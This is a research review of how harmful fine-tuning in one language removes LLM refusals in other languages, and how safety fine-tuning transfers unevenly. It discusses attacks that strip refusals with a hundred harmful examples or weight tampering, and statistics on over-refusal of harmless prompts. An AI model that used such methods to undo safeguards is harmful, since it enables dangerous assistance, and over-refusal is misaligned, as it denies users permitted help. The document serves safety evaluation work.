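# How Harmful Fine-Tuning and Safety Fine-Tuning Spread Across Languages

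## Background: fine-tuning, refusal and languages in one model

A large language model is a program that continues text, usually in dozens of languages. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The models learn to refuse from examples, and later training can weaken or strengthen the refusals. Because a model uses the same numerical weights for every language, training in one language can also change how it answers in the others. Researchers have studied this spread for two kinds of further training. *Harmful fine-tuning* trains a safety-trained model on examples that comply with dangerous requests. *Safety fine-tuning* trains a model to refuse such requests or avoid harmful text. Harmful fine-tuning in one language tends to undo refusals in many, while safety fine-tuning spreads less evenly and helps least in languages in which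 the model has seen little text.

### How a model gets its languages and its refusals

Training has two main stages, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, describes both. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns Italian, for example, from the Italian web pages in that text, and training on them adjusts the same weights as training on English pages. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a good deal of language and many facts but does not yet behave like an assistant.

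The amount of text varies greatly between languages. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported that 8% were multilingual, with the rest covering general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. Its software sorted web documents into 176 languages, so the 8% was divided among many languages. The web is also weighted towards English, though less heavily. English accounted for 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

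The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. *Preference training* follows, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model trains a second model on these pairs to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Meta used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and also added its safety measures at this stage. The result is a *safety-trained model*, which follows instructions but refuses harmful ones.

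Ordinary instruction-following transfers across languages with little multilingual training data. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) reports that instruction data in as few as two languages was enough to make mainly English models follow instructions in others as well. Much practice has in effect relied on refusals transferring in the same way. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing gap between languages in safety research. A later review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), finds that most methods for making models safe began with English and depend on large sets of human-labelled examples, which most languages lack.

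Llama 3's safety tuning covers more languages than that of many models. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a study of factual knowledge across countries, Meta tuned it for safety in eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. These are still a small fraction of the languages in which the model will produce some kind of answer.

Fine-tuning need not touch all of a model's weights. Many experiments use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

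*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is much smaller than either *d* or *k*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an *r* of 8, the correction has about 65,500 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the original, or 0.4%. The method saves memory. It does not confine the change to one language, since the correction sits on top of weights that every language uses.

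### High-resource and low-resource languages

A *high-resource* language has a lot of text in a model's pretraining data, and a *low-resource* language has little. In experiments on transfer, the label therefore depends on the model as well as the language. Hindi, for example, has hundreds of millions of speakers. About 2% of Llama 2's pretraining data was in human languages other than English, and *Do You Know About My Nation?* notes that Hindi does not seem to be among them. Hindi was later among the languages in which Meta tuned the next generation, Llama 3, for safety.

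Two per cent of Llama 2's 1.8 trillion tokens is roughly 36 billion, while eight per cent of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion is about 1.2 trillion, more than thirty times as much. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* found Llama 3 clearly better in Greek and Hindi, both low-resource under Llama 2, and suggested that their share of the data had grown. Icelandic still appeared to be low-resource. These conclusions about the data are inferred from performance, because Meta has not published the breakdown by language. Outsiders know even less about the language mix of many closed models.

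English is not always a model's only dominant language. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a multilingual safety training method, treats English as the dominant language of Meta's Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-2, but treats both English and Chinese as dominant in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. An experiment that trains in Chinese may therefore be using a strong language in Qwen2.5 but a weaker one in Llama-3.1 or Gemma-2.

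Scarce text leaves gaps in a model's vocabulary. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that models also often break words in under-represented scripts into many small fragments, which makes the meaning harder to recover. A request in such a language can therefore reach the later layers in a poorer form than its English translation does, before any question of refusing arises.

### The grid of training and evaluation languages

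Every experiment on this subject has a *training language*, the language of the fine-tuning data, and an *evaluation language*, in which the researchers test the model afterwards. Put one on each axis and the experiments fall into a grid. Each cell holds a *violation rate*: the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. (Papers also call it attack success rate or compliance rate, with somewhat different ways of counting.)

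Here is a small grid for harmful fine-tuning. The numbers are pure invention and describe no real model.

| Training language (invented data) | Tested in English | Tested in French | Tested in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| English | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| French | 60% | 65% | 40% |
| Bengali | 35% | 35% | 65% |

The table shows uneven transfer. Training in English does nearly as much damage in French as in English, and much less in Bengali. With no transfer, only the diagonal would change, so training in English would raise the English rate to 65% and leave French at 5% and Bengali at 15%. With full transfer, training in English would raise the rate by 60 points in all three languages, to 65% in English and French and 75% in Bengali.

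The rises matter more here than the levels, because 15 points of Bengali's 40% violation rate were there before fine-tuning. The *transfer ratio* therefore divides the rise in another language by the rise in the training language. From English to French it is 55/60, or 0.92, and from English to Bengali it is 25/60, or 0.42. From Bengali to English it is 30/50, or 0.6, so transfer between two languages need not be equal both ways. The ratio is unstable when the rate in the training language barely rises, and it is also limited for a language that starts near 100%, which has little room to rise.

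Safety fine-tuning fits the same grid, but the entries are falls in the rate of harmful answers instead of rises. In another invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 60% of requests in all three languages, and safety training in English lowers this to 10% in English, 20% in French and 45% in Bengali. The falls are 50, 40 and 15 points, so the ratios to the English fall are 0.8 for French and 0.3 for Bengali. The grid can also have rows for *benign fine-tuning*, which uses ordinary data with no harmful content, and for training on a mixture of languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024), for example, compares supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on translated data, in single languages and in several at once.

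Few experiments fill a full grid, since each row needs its own training run and each cell its own test. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) filled one in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They translated a set of harmful English examples into eight other languages, fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each of the nine versions, and tested every copy in all nine languages, which makes 81 cells besides the starting rates. An experiment that trains only in English fills a single row, so it can show how far the effects of English training spread but not whether English is special.

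### Recognition, disposition and competence

A violation rate counts a model's answers, which depend on whether the model recognizes that a request is harmful (*recognition*), whether it tends to refuse such requests (*disposition*), and, if it does not refuse, whether it knows the language and the subject well enough to write something useful (*competence*). Any of these could be common to all of a model's languages or particular to some of them, and the grid alone does not show which.

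Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish a model's recognition of a harmful request from its disposition to refuse, even though a model that recognizes a harmful request normally refuses it. They examined the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of three open chat models at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. At the earlier point, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one (*over-refusal*). At the later point, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

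From the average difference between the groups at each point, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction and a *refusal direction*, a direction in the activations whose strength affects whether the model refuses. On Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Directions that differ geometrically can still have the same function, so the researchers also ran a causal test. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made the model produce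 refusing words.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, and it began to comply with harmful requests it had not seen in training. Its internal harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed, however many harmful examples they used, so in that test the training removed the model's disposition to refuse but left its recognition of harm largely intact.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to detect harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered before any harmful fine-tuning. It caught 93.9% of them on Llama 2 but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. So in the two newer models, many of the wrong answers coincided with a failure to recognise the harm. The experiments give good reason to treat recognition and disposition as separate, but they used standard English request sets, so they give no direct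 evidence that either is shared across languages.

Refusal is easier to separate from competence in languages that a model handles well. Poppi and colleagues gave their harmfully fine-tuned models a multilingual test of general knowledge, and the models could still answer questions, so the fine-tuning had not simply broken them. The two are harder to separate in low-resource languages, where a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer of little use. Meta's safety testers found that prompts in low-resource languages could draw violating answers from Llama 3, but the answers were often poor, which limited their value to an attacker. *The Language Barrier* also reports less relevant answers in such languages and attributes this to weaker instruction-following. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that when a model's output in a language is unstable, safety tests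 partly measure basic failures of grammar.

A low violation rate in Bengali after harmful training in English could mean that the model still refuses harmful requests, or that it complies in Bengali too garbled to count as harmful. Safety training in English can strengthen the model's tendency to refuse, but this can help in Bengali only if the model first detects that the Bengali request is harmful.

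### The two questions

One question is whether harmful fine-tuning in one language also removes refusals in languages absent from the training data, and whether recognition and competence are lost too. Another is what safety fine-tuning in one language adds in others. Early evidence on the second question was mixed. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested chat models in several languages and found some signs that English safety training carries over, but concluded that developers still had to work on the other languages directly.

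Experiments on harmful fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning usually start from different kinds of model. Harmful fine-tuning starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, often in several languages, and weakens that refusal. Safety fine-tuning may start from a base model, or from one that refuses badly, and has to create or strengthen refusal. A gap between the two transfer ratios could therefore come from the starting model, the training method or the way the model represents safety. Researchers have to separate these causes before they can draw conclusions about how the model represents safety.

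## How refusal is measured across languages, and where the measure misleads

In most studies of refusal across several languages, researchers translate a set of harmful English requests, collect a model's answers, and have a second language model, the *judge*, label each one. Errors can enter at every step, and they are more likely in a language that the translation software, the tested model and the judge all handle poorly. Part of a gap in refusal rates between English and Hausa may therefore come from measurement errors.

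### Translation in both directions

Translation can change a request before the model sees it. For *IndicSafe*, a safety test in twelve South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate the prompts, and reviewers still replaced 28 of the 720 they checked. Machine translation can need far more repair. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint test in ten languages by government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere, in which the software used for Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin. Even an accurate translation may not test what the original did. A prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poems was not a harmful request to annotators who applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

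The judge then reads either the original answer or an English translation of it. *The Language Barrier* used one translation model in both directions, and the paper acknowledges that this adds noise and that no human checked the labels. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, had native speakers review the prompts but translated the answers back by machine, assuming that a judge can usually recognise compliance in an imperfect translation. That assumption is reasonable for a fluent answer but less safe for a garbled one, which translation may garble further or turn into something that reads like an answer. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, did not translate the answers because their preliminary tests gave more accurate labels without translation.

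### Three classes of answer and two rates

*The Language Barrier* separates refusal from failure to understand by using three labels. An answer is *harmful* if the model engages with the request and produces harmful content, *harmless* if the model recognises the malicious intent and refuses, and *irrelevant* if the answer is nonsense or misses the instruction. Two rates follow:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

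following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all

The harmful rate leaves irrelevant answers out of its denominator, while a violation rate keeps them in.

GPT-4's following rate, the share of its answers that were relevant to the request, was at least 98% in nine high-resource languages and 65% to 82% in nine low-resource languages. Its harmful rate, the share of those relevant answers that were harmful, was 0% to 2% in the high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. In Hausa, the following rate was 76% and the harmful rate was 32%. Out of every 100 Hausa answers, 24 were irrelevant, about 24 were harmful, and the remaining 52 were refusals. The violation rate, the share of all answers that were harmful, was therefore 24%.

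The choice of denominator can change which language looks worse. GPT-4 had a higher harmful rate in Kamba, spoken in Kenya, than in Armenian, 28% against 26%. But it followed only 65% of the Kamba requests and 82% of the Armenian ones, so its violation rate was lower in Kamba, at 18 harmful answers per 100 requests against 21. The harmful rate is the better guide to how the model tends to respond once it has understood a request, and the violation rate to how often someone asking in that language would get a harmful answer.

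A harmful rate is also less reliable when it excludes most answers. In the paper's training experiments, the Llama 2 base model followed only about 25% of requests in low-resource languages, so its 80% harmful rate in those languages is based on about a quarter of its answers.

### Results from newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its figures are now mostly of historical interest. Atil and colleagues tested newer models on AdvBench, the source of the requests in *The Language Barrier*. On plain translated requests, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers less than 2% of the time in each of Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 52%, 35% and 34% of the requests in those languages, against 1.7% in English. These results are only loosely comparable with GPT-4's, because all three languages are better resourced than Kamba. The judge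 could also label an answer "invalid", but the published rates cover only unsafe answers, so some of the answers behind a near-zero rate may have been invalid rather than refusals.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested recent open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B complied with 0.5% of the original English requests and an average of 0.4% of the translated ones. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rate rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while for Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. So not all language models show the gap that GPT-4 showed, though an average over 60 languages can hide high compliance in a few of them.

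Refusal counts look worse. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that refusal falls from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four of those languages. These results can all be true, because a model that stops refusing does not necessarily start giving harmful answers.

### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

*Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a blog report by volunteers in Cohere Labs' research community, tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mix English with another language, such as Hindi or Romanian. Some answers were in the wrong language, some treated the request as a translation exercise, and others were incoherent. The volunteers labeled these answers *confused*, separate from refusals and harmful answers. Before any fine-tuning, Tiny Aya refused 66% of the prompts, gave confused answers to about 30%, and gave harmful answers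 to about 4%. If the only labels had been safe and harmful, the confused answers would have counted as safe, bringing the safe total to about 96%.

The table below applies the same measures to both sets of answers, using rounded figures. Because the models, prompts and exact labels differ between the sets, the table is useful for comparing the measures but not the models.

| Measure | GPT-4 in Hausa | Tiny Aya on mixed-language prompts |
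|---|---|---|
| Refusals, share of all answers | 52% | 66% |
| Harmful answers, share of all answers | 24% | 4% |
| Irrelevant or confused answers, share of all answers | 24% | 30% |
| "Safe" if a judge has only two labels | 76% | 96% |
| Harmful rate, leaving out irrelevant or confused answers | 32% | 6% |

The Tiny Aya work is preliminary. The volunteers had little computing time and tested only a small set of cases, and their explanation for the confusion is still a hypothesis. They also fine-tuned the model on harmful English examples, after which 44% to 45% of answers were confused. The measured harm depended strongly on the training settings, rising sharply in one configuration and staying much lower in another. If two papers report different amounts of spread from harmful fine-tuning, the reason may be that one model was trained harder. Comparing languages within one paper, under the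 same settings, is safer than comparing results across papers.

Confusion can also distort the transfer ratio. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and Bengali until harmful fine-tuning in English removes all refusals in both languages. If it then answers 40% of the Bengali requests with gibberish, its violation rate rises by 100 percentage points in English and 60 in Bengali. The transfer ratio is 0.6, which looks like partial protection in Bengali even though the model no longer refuses anything there. The harmful rate from *The Language Barrier* would be 100% in both languages.

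In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no safety tuning had a perfect refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa prompts. But a judge rated 96.2% of these "refusals" as low quality and 0.4% as high quality, and manual inspection showed that the model often had not engaged with the prompt.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) appears to report the opposite result for Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, but low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. The Hausa study seems to have counted failures to understand as refusals, while the Yoruba study seems not to have. Similar behaviour could therefore produce a refusal rate of 100% in one paper and 0% in another. Poor comprehension does not explain every low rate of harm in Yoruba, since Google's Gemini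 2.0 Flash combined a low rate with good comprehension.

### How well judges agree with native speakers

Adding a label for confused answers helps only if the judge can apply it. Researchers usually check this by having native speakers label a sample, but the raw share of matching labels can flatter a judge. Suppose a judge and a human each call 90% of answers safe, and their labels match on 92%. Chance alone would produce matches on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

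κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

For *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o labelled answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and eighteen bilingual annotators checked its labels on 3,000 answers. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. In a separate sample of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe answers labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe, so these errors tended to understate harm. Some of the confusion came from the instructions, which counted an appropriate refusal as "safe" even though refusal had its own label.

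Errors of this size make some headline figures hard to interpret. *IndicSafe* reports that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. But even if the model behaved identically in every language, a judge that was wrong independently on 10% of answers would label all twelve correctly only 28% of the time (0.9 to the twelfth power). Judge errors may therefore account for part of the reported inconsistency.

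*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports that the judge agreed with native speakers much more often when sorting answers into safe and unsafe than when using a finer scale. With the two labels, kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. This creates a trade-off for study designers, since the simpler labels are more reliable but hide the confused answers. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, found that GPT-5 as a judge matched human labels 93% of the time on average across ten languages. That is encouraging, but unlike kappa, the figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance.

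Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), so disagreement does not simply depend on how much text is available in a language. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers, including in English. Most languages had few annotators, so the differences between languages may partly reflect how strict each annotator was. Models also tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a method that searches for stock refusal phrases could miss indirect refusals.

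Researchers who use several judges must also decide whether one judge is enough to count an answer as harmful or whether all must agree. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same answers in English and in machine translations into five other languages, which isolates the effect of language on the judges. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. For requests about violence and other overt harms, alpha on whether an answer was safe fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, though raw agreement barely moved, from 92% in English to 90% in Telugu. The judges agreed far more on whether the model had refused, with an alpha of 0.90 in English and 0.92 in Telugu. Agreement on the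 safety of advice in regulated fields such as finance was close to zero in every language. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, but it suggests that refusals are easier to count consistently than harm.

Suppose two judges each flag 50 of 100 English answers and 50 of 100 Telugu answers as harmful. They flag 45 of the same answers in English but only 35 in Telugu. If both judges must agree, the violation rate is 45% in English and 35% in Telugu. If one flag is enough, the rates are 55% and 65%, so which language looks safer depends on the rule. The institutes' follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), moved to two judges, and its annotators also recorded the quality of the output.

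The model used as a judge may also refuse to assess a response. In an early trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. If researchers drop these cases, they lose much of the data they set out to collect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds studies that pool agreement across languages, and one that relies on a figure established in English. Neither practice shows whether the judge can read a particular language, such as Telugu.

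### What a trustworthy comparison reports

A study should report refusals, harmful answers and confused answers as shares of all requests, for every language, before and after fine-tuning. The three shares add up to 100%, and a reader can calculate either kind of harm rate from them. The study should also say whether the judge read translations, how it handled failed judgments, and how well the judge's labels matched those of native speakers in each language.

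Over-refusal should be reported with these figures, because a model can score well on harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both complied with 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless requests built to resemble them, while GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, since human raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened request still read as harmful.

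The last requirement is a test of general ability in the evaluation language. The Hausa model with the perfect refusal rate gave helpful answers to only 25.6% of harmless prompts, so its refusals may not show that it is safe.

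## Harmful training in one language: what is lost in the others

A model fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples in English stops refusing most harmful requests in English and in several other languages. In an early report of this, *Shadow Alignment* (October 2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned eight safety-trained open models from five organisations on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs in English. They then asked each model 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training data. Before the fine-tuning, the models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions. Afterwards, every model gave violating answers to at least 98%.

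The researchers also translated the 200 questions into Chinese and French with Google Translate and used them to retest two of the models, Meta's Llama 2 13B and the Chinese company Baichuan's Baichuan 2 13B. The fine-tuning data contained neither language.

| Model | Tested in | Before | After | Rise in points | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | English | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.5 | |
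| Llama 2 13B | Chinese | 19.5% | 98.5% | 79.0 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | French | 19.0% | 92.5% | 73.5 | 0.74 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | English | 19.0% | 99.5% | 80.5 | |
| Baichuan 2 13B | Chinese | 7.0% | 88.0% | 81.0 | 1.01 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | French | 17.5% | 97.0% | 79.5 | 0.99 |

These starting rates come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives them as 19.0% in Chinese and 17.5% in French, but in the table both figures are French rates, from two different models.

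Baichuan 2 lost about as many refusals in Chinese and French as in English. Llama 2's ratios look lower mainly because it had more refusals to lose in English. Its non-refusal rate in Chinese started at 19.5%, so it could rise by at most 80.5 points, and it rose by 79. In French the rate rose by 73.5 points out of a possible 81, so the model probably still refused a few French prompts.

Chinese and French both have plenty of text online, so these results are weak evidence about low-resource languages. The harmful training was only in English, so it is also unclear whether training in another language would have the same effect.

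### Nine training languages instead of one

Poppi and colleagues took up that second question a year later, in a paper published in the *Findings* of the NAACL conference in April 2025. They describe themselves as the first to identify the spread of harmful fine-tuning across languages, and they do not cite *Shadow Alignment*, in which Yang and colleagues had already shown that training in English removed refusals in Chinese and French. The claim to be first is therefore wrong about the basic observation, but the full grid of nine languages in six scripts was new.

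The researchers used two safety-trained models, Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 100 harmful pairs at random from a public English collection and machine-translated them into the other training languages. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, and Aya Red-teaming, a set of about 1,000. Two models classified every answer, Meta's unsafe-text classifier Llama Guard 3 and the much larger chat model Llama-3.1-405B. An answer counted as harmful only if both flagged it. This rule lowers the rates, and the tests and models differ from those in *Shadow Alignment*, so rates of 50% in one paper and 98% in the other do not mean that one model was twice as damaged.

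For Qwen-2, English training had these effects:

| Tested in | Before | After | Rise in points | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 50.8 | |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6 | 0.96 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 44.1 | 0.87 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 39.1 | 0.77 |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 31.0 | 0.61 |

The damage spread to all four of the other languages, but unevenly. Italian ended almost level with English, and its ratio is below 1 mostly because it started higher. Bengali and Arabic, however, ended at lower rates than English. Dividing each rise by the most it could have been gives ratios of 0.92 for Italian, 0.80 for Arabic and 0.67 for Bengali, so the order stays the same. With 315 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The gap between English and Chinese is smaller than that, so it means little, but the gap between English and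 Bengali is much larger.

The results for Llama-3.1 count against a general rule that Bengali refusals are somewhat protected because models are weaker in Bengali. After English training, its violation rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. Bengali still had the smallest rise of the three, but it ended about level with Italian, whereas on Qwen-2 it ended 10 points below Italian.

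### When the training language is not English

Poppi and colleagues found that harmful training in any one of the nine languages produced high violation rates in all the others as well. A filter that recognised harmful fine-tuning examples only in English would let through Italian or Hindi ones, and these would weaken English refusals too. The researchers therefore recommend filtering in every language.

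In one odd cell of the grid, Qwen-2 had a higher violation rate in English than in Chinese after harmful training in Chinese. Both languages had started at 0.0% in the comparison above, so the transfer ratio from Chinese to English would be over 1. Poppi and colleagues attribute the spread to safety-related weights that the languages share, but if that were the whole explanation, training in Chinese should do at least as much damage in Chinese as in any other language.

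They offer several possible explanations. Chinese training may have had local effects that left more of the Chinese safeguards in place, or English refusals may be easier to damage. The judges may also have been better at spotting harm in English, and differences in sentence structure may affect how well safety behaviour generalises. The judging is especially suspect, because requiring both judges to agree would lower the measured Chinese rate if they disagreed more often about Chinese answers. Human labels on a sample of answers in both languages would help settle this.

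The Chinese result also comes from comparing two languages that Qwen models handle well, so it doesn't show that training in a language a model handles poorly generally does more damage in one it handles well.

### Did the models keep their other abilities?

Harmful fine-tuning is more dangerous if the model stays useful afterwards, so both papers tested general ability. Poppi and colleagues tested general knowledge with a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. They concluded that the models kept their abilities, but for Qwen-2 this holds better in some languages than in others.

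| Qwen-2 MMLU score | English | Chinese | Italian | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful training | 67.3 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| After training in English | 69.5 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 51.1 | 42.0 |
| After training in Italian | 69.4 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| After training in Chinese | 69.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 51.3 | 42.4 |

After the training, Qwen-2's scores rose slightly in English and Chinese, fell by 3 to 4 points in Italian and Arabic, and fell by more than 8 in Bengali. Guessing among four options scores about 25, so Qwen-2's margin over guessing in Bengali shrank by a third, from 25.5 points to 17. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well open models withstand changes to their weights, accepts an attack's results only if a related exam score falls by no more than 10%. Qwen-2's 17% fall in Bengali would fail a similar requirement,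 while its falls of about 6% in Italian and Arabic would pass.

Oddly, the training language makes almost no difference to these scores. Bengali falls to about 42 whether the harmful examples were in English, Italian or Chinese. The fine-tuning may have weakened the model in general, with the largest drop in its weakest language. Or the researchers may have tested the original model differently from the fine-tuned copies, which would shift every copy's score by the same amount. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

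If the loss is real, Bengali's low transfer ratio of 0.61 may partly reflect garbled answers rather than continued refusals. Poppi and colleagues report only the share of harmful answers, so their figures can't distinguish garbled answers from refusals.

Llama-3.1 lost much less. After English training, its score fell from 66.3 to 65.7 in English, from 57.1 to 55.9 in French and from 42.9 to 41.8 in Hindi. In Tagalog it rose from 31.9 to 32.6, but those scores are so close to guessing that there was little measurable knowledge to lose. The paper gives no Bengali score for Llama-3.1, although a comparison with Qwen-2 would be most informative in that language.

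Yang and colleagues tested multilingual ability with TyDiQA, a question-answering test in 11 languages. Llama 2 13B's score hardly changed, from 27.6 to 27.3, while Baichuan 2 13B's fell from 26.1 to 23.0. Each score is an average across all the languages, so a large loss in one of them could go unnoticed.

### Other explanations and gaps in coverage

In the nine-language experiment, Poppi and colleagues followed earlier work by including a general instruction to comply with users in the training dialogues, alongside the harmful questions and answers. The model may therefore have learned both to answer harmful requests and to do whatever users ask. The second lesson has no obvious tie to one language, so it might spread more easily than the first. The results don't show how much of the spread each lesson caused.

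Ordinary fine-tuning may also contribute. Hawkins and colleagues found that even harmless training data raised compliance with harmful requests as much as fourfold in some settings. A comparison run with 100 harmless dialogues and the same instruction to comply would help with both problems, since harmful content could not have caused any rise it produced. Such training seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, given how far the rates rose from near zero, but it might explain some of the differences between languages.

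The English training examples were originals, so machine-translation errors in the training data cannot explain the uneven spread from English. Such errors could weaken training in Bengali or Tagalog, and a comparison of English and Bengali as training languages would then partly reflect a difference in text quality. Neither paper reports how good its translations were.

The nine languages also exclude those for which transfer is most in doubt. Bengali and Tagalog come closest to being low-resource, yet both have far more text online than languages such as Hausa or Yoruba. Poppi and colleagues note that the available test sets and judges limited their choice of languages.

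### Newer, larger and hosted models

Both main experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A literature search found no repeat of the nine-language grid on models from 2025 or 2026. *TamperBench*, which includes Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models, comes closest. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning in French. For each pair of model and attack, they searched over training settings for the most harmful result that kept the loss of general ability within the 10% limit. This addresses the concern that, in earlier comparisons, one model may have received harsher training than another.

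They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The French attack averaged 0.76, compared with 0.82 for harmful fine-tuning of all the model's weights and 0.81 for harmful fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. StrongREJECT's requests are in English, so the result suggests that harmful French training damages English refusals nearly as much as the standard attacks do.

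The averages don't give a transfer ratio because they measure final levels rather than increases, and some models rarely refused to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering. The 21 models also include base models, which had no safety training, and five versions of Llama 3 with special defences. The benchmark has no matching French test, so it can't show whether refusals fell more in French than in English.

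The same researchers ran a few attacks on larger models. After harmful fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-parameter model in its family. The researchers did not run the French attack on these larger models. Larger models generally handle more languages better, so they are probably at least as prone to the spread, but this is a guess. Today's leading systems may also be much larger than 70 billion parameters.

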